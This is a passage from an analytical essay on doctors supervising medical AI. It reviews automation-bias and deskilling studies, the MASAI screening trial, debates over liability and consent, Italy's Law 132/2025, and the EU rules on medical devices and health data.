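Montomoli and colleagues cite an early experiment on bad advice, *Do as AI say* (2021), by Gaube and colleagues. In it, 265 doctors, 138 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays accompanied by diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Doctors may therefore be swayed by bad advice whatever its source, which is a concern for a system in which a doctor's main job is to check advice.

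*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a more recent trial, which used a chatbot. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with the chatbot's recommendations available, but for one group the researchers put errors into three of the recommendations. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with sound advice. All the doctors had been trained in AI and were free to ignore the recommendations. For Benanti, this means that a hospital cannot assume supervision works just because the supervisor is trained and can reject the AI's advice.

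Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, then a leading AI model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access to GPT-4 therefore gained little of its advantage, which is evidence against the claim that adding a doctor improves the result.

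The same group got better results from pairing doctors with AI when it tested treatment decisions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a randomised trial with 92 doctors, those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who did not. They scored within one point of GPT-4 alone, but the margin of error ran from 9 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial does not show whether the doctors added anything. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which makes it harder for a supervisor to improve on them unless doctors have also become better at using them.

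Both GPT-4 trials used written cases in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the patient is confused or afraid to take the medicine. The trials did not test this work, so they probably understate what a doctor contributes.

### Losing the skill to supervise

Supervision also depends on a skill that doctors can lose. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. When doctors did colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

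A fall of six percentage points within a few months is large, particularly among experienced doctors. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Heavier workloads could also explain some of the fall. The result fits the warning by Montomoli and colleagues that doctors could become "passive executors". If later studies confirm the result, hospitals that want competent supervisors may have to schedule regular work without AI, even though patients could get slightly worse examinations on those days.

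### Where doctors and AI did well together

The best evidence for AI as an assistant comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

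Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These are cancers found between screening rounds, which screening may have missed. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that screening with AI was no worse by this measure. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI.

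MASAI supports Benanti's view that AI can improve doctors' work without replacing them, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. But no group of women was screened by AI alone, so the trial does not show that the radiologists improved on the program's results. The gain also came with much less human checking than before. The radiologists concentrated on the women most likely to have cancer, which is a more promising use of a supervisor than requiring a signature on every result.

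### Safer care and the right to decide

A supervising doctor makes AI-assisted care safer in some settings but not in others. Supervision is most likely to help when the program makes errors that a doctor can recognise, or when the doctor knows something about the patient that the program doesn't. It is least likely to help when a very accurate program does a narrow task and the doctor sees only the information the program has gathered. A hospital could test whether supervision helps by comparing doctors with AI, AI alone and doctors alone on the same kind of patient.

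Benanti also argues on moral grounds that a person should decide about another person's care, because a program is "something" and not "someone". Accuracy figures alone can't refute this. Even if Nolla's program chose the right cream for every patient, someone who accepted this argument could still object to the second stage of the pilot, when the prescription goes out before a doctor has seen it. A defender of the pilot might reply that the patient decided by choosing to use the app, but Benanti's rule is about the doctor.

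Accuracy does affect how much harm could result from following the moral claim. In the invented example with the better program, keeping the doctor's check means 13 extra errors per 1,000 patients. Many people might accept those errors to keep a person in charge if they are unneeded eye appointments. But if they are missed cancers, the patients affected could reasonably ask why they should be harmed for the sake of the principle.

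The moral claim is easiest to defend where there is no single correct answer. Whether a mammogram shows cancer is a question of fact that later tests can usually settle. But the decision to keep an unconscious patient on a ventilator also depends on what that patient would have wanted and which risks are worth taking. Even if a program could predict the chance of survival better than any doctor, someone would still have to decide whether that chance justified the treatment.

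## Responsibility, consent and control of health data

Under Benanti's rule, a doctor makes the final decision about a patient on a ventilator, whatever the software predicts. But the rule does not settle who should be held responsible if that decision harms the patient, whether anyone should have told the patient about the software, or who may use the patient's records to build the next version.

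### Who answers when something goes wrong

Benanti's example of two doctors who disagree about a patient also concerns blame. If one had to be right and the other wrong, he told FBK Magazine, "there would be a guilty party and an innocent one". But he described a large area of human choice in which different solutions can each seem to achieve the good possible at that moment. On this view, a doctor who rejects a program's advice has not made a mistake just because the patient then does badly.

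But the remark applies only to reasonable disagreement. If a program recommends ten times the safe dose because of a coding error, someone is at fault. Benanti leaves the decision with the doctor, but that doesn't necessarily mean the doctor should take the blame.

Smith, Birchley and Ives reject that conclusion in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*. They object that developers present the doctor as the decision-maker and then leave the doctor to bear the consequences. For example, an IBM consultant said that the company's Watson system "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". Smith and her co-authors call the doctor a "moral crumple zone" because the doctor absorbs the blame for a system that other people built, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

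Their main argument is that hospitals buy such a program because it can process information that a doctor can't, so if its reasoning is also opaque, the doctor has no reliable way to spot its errors. The doctor may then be wrong either to follow its advice or to reject it. They argue that even if the hospital usually pays the compensation, a lawsuit still harms the doctor professionally and personally, and a developer who is never liable has little reason to make a product safer than sales require. They conclude that doctors and developers should share moral responsibility, and that dividing it fairly depends largely on what each could have foreseen.

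A program might recommend too high a dose for patients with kidney failure. If the developer knew that its data included few such patients and didn't disclose this, the developer could have foreseen the error but the doctor could not. If the datasheet carried a clear warning and the doctor ignored it, more of the blame belongs to the doctor. If the hospital received the warning but never passed it on to its staff, the hospital is at fault too. A doctor made the final decision in all three cases, so that fact alone does not determine who is to blame.

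Smith and colleagues accept that their argument is weaker if a program can explain its results well enough for a doctor to judge them. In *Atto medico* ("The medical act"), the philosopher Mario De Caro draws a different conclusion from opacity. He suggests that a doctor may be less to blame for following a certified and validated program, but that an opaque program increases the doctor's responsibility if the doctor cannot explain the final decision. That is reasonable if the doctor chose an opaque tool when better ones were available, but harsh if the hospital installed the tool and expects staff to use it.

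In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) look at what happens when many people could be responsible. Their example is a "digital tumour board", a program that helps specialists choose a treatment for breast cancer. It learns from doctors' past decisions, scores each option and lists similar earlier cases. If its recommendation harms a patient, those who might be responsible include the developers, the hospital, the doctor and even the people whose data the system uses.

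Some philosophers think that AI creates a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control to be held responsible. Bleher and Braun argue that a gap is avoidable, and appears when responsibility is shared among several people and they manage this badly. Medicine already manages some shared responsibility. In Germany, a patient may be able to hold the attending doctor, the medical director and the hospital responsible for the same poor outcome, depending on the contracts. The danger is that everyone waits for someone else to act. For example, a developer and a hospital may each assume that the other tested the program on local patients.

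Benanti's position allows responsibility to be shared. When Montomoli and colleagues compare AI to cars, they want manufacturers as well as drivers to follow rules, and their traceability requirement gives developers duties long before a doctor sees a result. But they leave accountability to guidelines that algorithmic stewardship is supposed to provide, so they do not explain how to divide blame in cases like the kidney example.

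### Italian law since 2025

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 is very close to Benanti's position. According to the text in Italy's official journal, Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), AI systems support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, while the decision "is always left" to doctors. The systems and their data must be reliable and periodically checked and updated. The article also bars the health system from using AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds.

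The article does not make the doctor solely responsible for the result. By contrast, Article 14, on public administration, says that the person who decides "remains the only one responsible" for measures taken with the help of AI. This difference in wording seems to leave more room in medicine for claims against developers and hospitals.

Italy's National Bioethics Committee (CNB) had asked for such claims in May 2020, in an opinion it prepared with the national committee on biosafety and biotechnology. *Intelligenza artificiale e medicina* (2020) describes a chain from the designer and the seller to the doctor, in which something could go wrong at any stage. The committees wanted patients to be able to claim directly against those responsible along the chain, as well as through their contract with the doctor and the hospital.

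The law has since become somewhat more favourable to patients. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, courts in civil cases presume that a breach caused the damage, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). This could help a patient who cannot prove how an opaque program led to an injury, although the patient presumably still has to show that somebody breached a duty. A draft decree from earlier in the year let victims claim directly from an insurer but did not make insurance compulsory, as NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports. The right to claim from an insurer would not help a victim if the company at fault was uninsured.

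The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. Another Italian decree, in force since 23 October, adapts national law to the EU's AI Act and changes the rules on doctors' continuing education, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026). The CNB recommended in 2020 that this education cover AI. Training also matters for liability, because it is hard to blame doctors for missing errors they were not taught to look for.

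### Software as a medical device

Benanti said in 2020 that software that suggests a therapy does not count as a medical device. This was already wrong as a general statement. Under the Medical Devices Directive, which still applied, software was a device if its manufacturer intended it for diagnosing or treating patients. The EU's Court of Justice had applied that test in 2017, holding that prescribing software was a device because it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it did not act on the body.

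Benanti's worry about weak control was better founded. The directive put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers could assess their own products. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is stricter. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in the highest class.

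His remark still fits general-purpose chatbots. Whether software is legally a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for, so a chatbot can suggest a therapy without being one, as long as its maker does not present it as a medical product. A doctor who consults such a chatbot relies on a tool that nobody was required to assess for that use.

### Telling patients and asking them

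Consent is hardest to obtain in intensive care, where patients often cannot speak for themselves. Montomoli and colleagues accept that the doctor may have to act in the patient's best interests without consent or advance instructions. They call for respect for patient autonomy but do not discuss whether doctors should tell patients or relatives that AI is in use.

Benanti seems to have said little elsewhere about consent to medical AI, though his older work on bioethics may deal with consent more generally. This is an omission in a position built around human decisions, because patients have decisions to make too. Doctors cannot ask first in an emergency, but they could still tell the family about the AI when it arrives and the patient after recovery. A hospital could also tell people before major surgery that its intensive care unit uses AI.

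When patients can consent, the main disagreement is over which uses of AI require it. In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025) treat most decision support like other hospital equipment, which doctors may mention but don't have to. They would require specific consent when the program makes the decision. For example, a monitor that shows how deeply a patient is anaesthetised needs no separate consent, but a system that uses this reading to set the dose does. Depending on local law, a hospital may also need consent before it sends patient data to an outside company.

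If hospitals followed Benanti's rule, AI would never make the decision, so consent would seem to be needed mainly for data. But an example from Shaw and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether the doctor or the AI has decided. A program predicts from a normal heart recording that the patient will develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The treatment is a blood-thinning drug for life, which increases the risk of bleeding. A doctor would prescribe it without having seen the irregular heartbeat or being able to verify the prediction. Shaw and colleagues require consent here. The need for it depends on whether the doctor can check the result, and that may be a better test for Benanti's rule too.

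In its 2020 opinion, the CNB asks that patients be told explicitly, as part of consent, whether a diagnosis or treatment comes only from a machine, or how far people control it. It also wants doctors to explain the risks, the benefits and the limits of what anyone can explain about an opaque system, and patients who do not want AI to have an alternative. De Caro also wants the consent process to cover the program's role and doctors to record the model, its version and what it recommended. That record would be useful in a later dispute about responsibility.

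Shaw and colleagues think that announcing every use of AI would waste patients' and doctors' time. They also warn that a patient who agrees to "AI" without an explanation has not made an informed choice. Offering an alternative will become harder if AI improves routine care. For example, a woman who refused AI in breast screening might get a less sensitive examination, and a doctor would have to tell her so. Shaw and colleagues suggest that hospitals may one day need to tell patients when they are *not* using AI.

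Italian law falls between these proposals. Article 7 gives patients a right to be informed that AI is in use, and Article 13 requires professionals to give their clients clear information about the AI systems they use. Neither article creates a separate right to refuse AI. Doctors still need a patient's consent to treatment, but the text leaves unclear whether a patient can accept an operation and refuse only the use of software to help plan it.

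### Who controls the data

In 2019 Benanti warned that health data can be reused without limit, and asked who should manage them. A blood sample runs out, but a hospital can copy the test result for any number of purposes, including some nobody had thought of when the patient gave the blood.

The pandemic soon made the question more urgent. In April 2020 Benanti published a booklet, *Se l'uomo non basta* ("If man is not enough"), on the hopes and fears raised by using technology against Covid-19. FBK Magazine describes it as an attempt to think about how to come out of the crisis still human. A month later, the CNB's opinion listed the uses of AI in the pandemic, from searching for a vaccine to tracking the population's behaviour.

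The 2024 paper has a different emphasis. Montomoli and colleagues write that data protection is an "instrumental value" that serves human dignity and well-being, not an absolute one. They argue that protecting patients may sometimes require uses of data that conflict with strict privacy rules, a dilemma they credit the philosopher Luciano Floridi with raising. But the article they cite is titled "On human dignity as a foundation for the right to privacy", and if dignity is the reason for keeping records private, it cannot simply be used as an argument for opening them.

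The two positions are partly compatible. A person can consistently want hospitals to reuse records for a tool that could save lives and object if an insurer uses the same records to raise premiums. The 2024 principle can explain the difference, since only the first use serves patients. But once a company holds a copy of the records, it may not need to ask permission again before the second use, which is the danger Benanti warned about in 2019.

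The paper also does not answer his 2019 question. It recommends weighing privacy carefully against the benefits but does not specify who should do this. If a hospital's Clinical AI Department did it, the people who wanted the data would be judging their own request.

Under Article 8 of Law 132/2025, public bodies, non-profit organisations and research hospitals may reuse health data for AI research without asking patients for further consent, provided that they remove direct identifiers such as names. Companies in the health sector may also do so if they work with one of these bodies on a research project. A general notice on a website is enough to inform patients. The researchers must notify the data protection authority and can start after thirty days unless it blocks them.

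This is much closer to the 2024 paper than to the 2019 warning. Removing names gives limited protection, because someone may still identify a patient by combining an unusual diagnosis with an age and a postcode. The CNB had already warned about re-identification, although it also considered whether shared data could be a "social good".

The European Health Data Space is an EU framework for exchanging and reusing health records. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, anyone who wants to reuse data will need a permit from a health data access body and will have to work in a secure environment from which they can't download personal data. The regulation forbids using the data for marketing, trying to re-identify patients, and making decisions that would harm the people concerned. Patients can opt out and later change their minds, but authorities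 may still use the data of those who opt out for some important public purposes.

Most of this is still years away:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's main detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Countries exchange patient summaries and prescriptions; reuse rules start for most data |
| March 2031 | Countries exchange images, laboratory results and discharge reports; reuse rules extend to remaining data, such as genomic data |
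| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the network for reuse |

The regulation addresses Benanti's worry by limiting who can access health data and for what purposes, but it does not limit how many times researchers can reuse a record. It also relies on an opt-out, so it protects people best if they know about it.

Another approach is to replace real records, where possible, with synthetic data, which are artificial records that reproduce statistical patterns in real ones. Article 8 allows researchers to create them from patient data, and Italy's agency for regional health services may issue guidelines. HealthDesk's *Sanità digitale e Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) notes that synthetic data still need checks for bias and for the risk of identifying someone.

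### Ethics and economic power

In January 2024, soon after the Italian government chose Benanti to lead its commission on AI and journalism, Andrea Capocci criticised his work as a whole in the newspaper il manifesto. Capocci argued that a focus on ethics does not bother the big technology companies, because it draws attention away from the economic power they depend on. Dealing with that power would require action on tax, privacy and labour law.

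The computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi, who signs as Beppe, discussed the article in a mailing-list post, *padre Benanti sostituisce Amato alla commissione algoritmi* (2024). He complained that politicians use "algoretica" to mean giving ethics to algorithms, although Benanti writes that this is impossible. Attardi says that when he pointed out the misunderstanding, Benanti replied that he would have to write another book. If the word can suggest that engineers will solve the problem inside the software, it is convenient for a government that does not want to regulate.

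Benanti's remarks on medicine answer part of Capocci's objection, because they show that he has not ignored power. In Avvenire he warned about hospitals that replace a human act to save money, and he has asked who manages health data, which is a question about who controls a valuable resource. He also told FBK Magazine that the problem with self-driving cars was less ethical reflection than the preferences people give to the economic values at stake. According to Maffettone in *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, a later book by Benanti describes how the democratisation of information became the greatest concentration of power in human history.

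Capocci's objection is stronger on remedies. Benanti told FBK that technology groups, some of them richer than many states, are made up of people who need to feel they are making the world better. He said that keeping the debate alive ensures that ethics "at least knocks at the doors" of institutions and large companies, and then "we'll see" whether anyone opens. He also wanted someone to monitor the agreement, but a monitor needs legal powers if a company refuses to listen.

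The CNB's opinion shows why this matters for doctors. A developer could change the range of test results that a program treats as normal, so that more patients appear to need a drug. The developer could also steer doctors towards one class of medicine or more expensive equipment. A doctor who makes every final decision could still unknowingly serve the developer's interests. Preventing this requires independent checks and penalties, which are closer to what Capocci wanted than to a voluntary commitment.

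HealthDesk reports that France has begun moving its national health data platform to a European cloud after years on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was one of the first companies to sign the Rome Call, but its commitment to privacy and transparency could not settle whether a foreign company should host a country's medical records.
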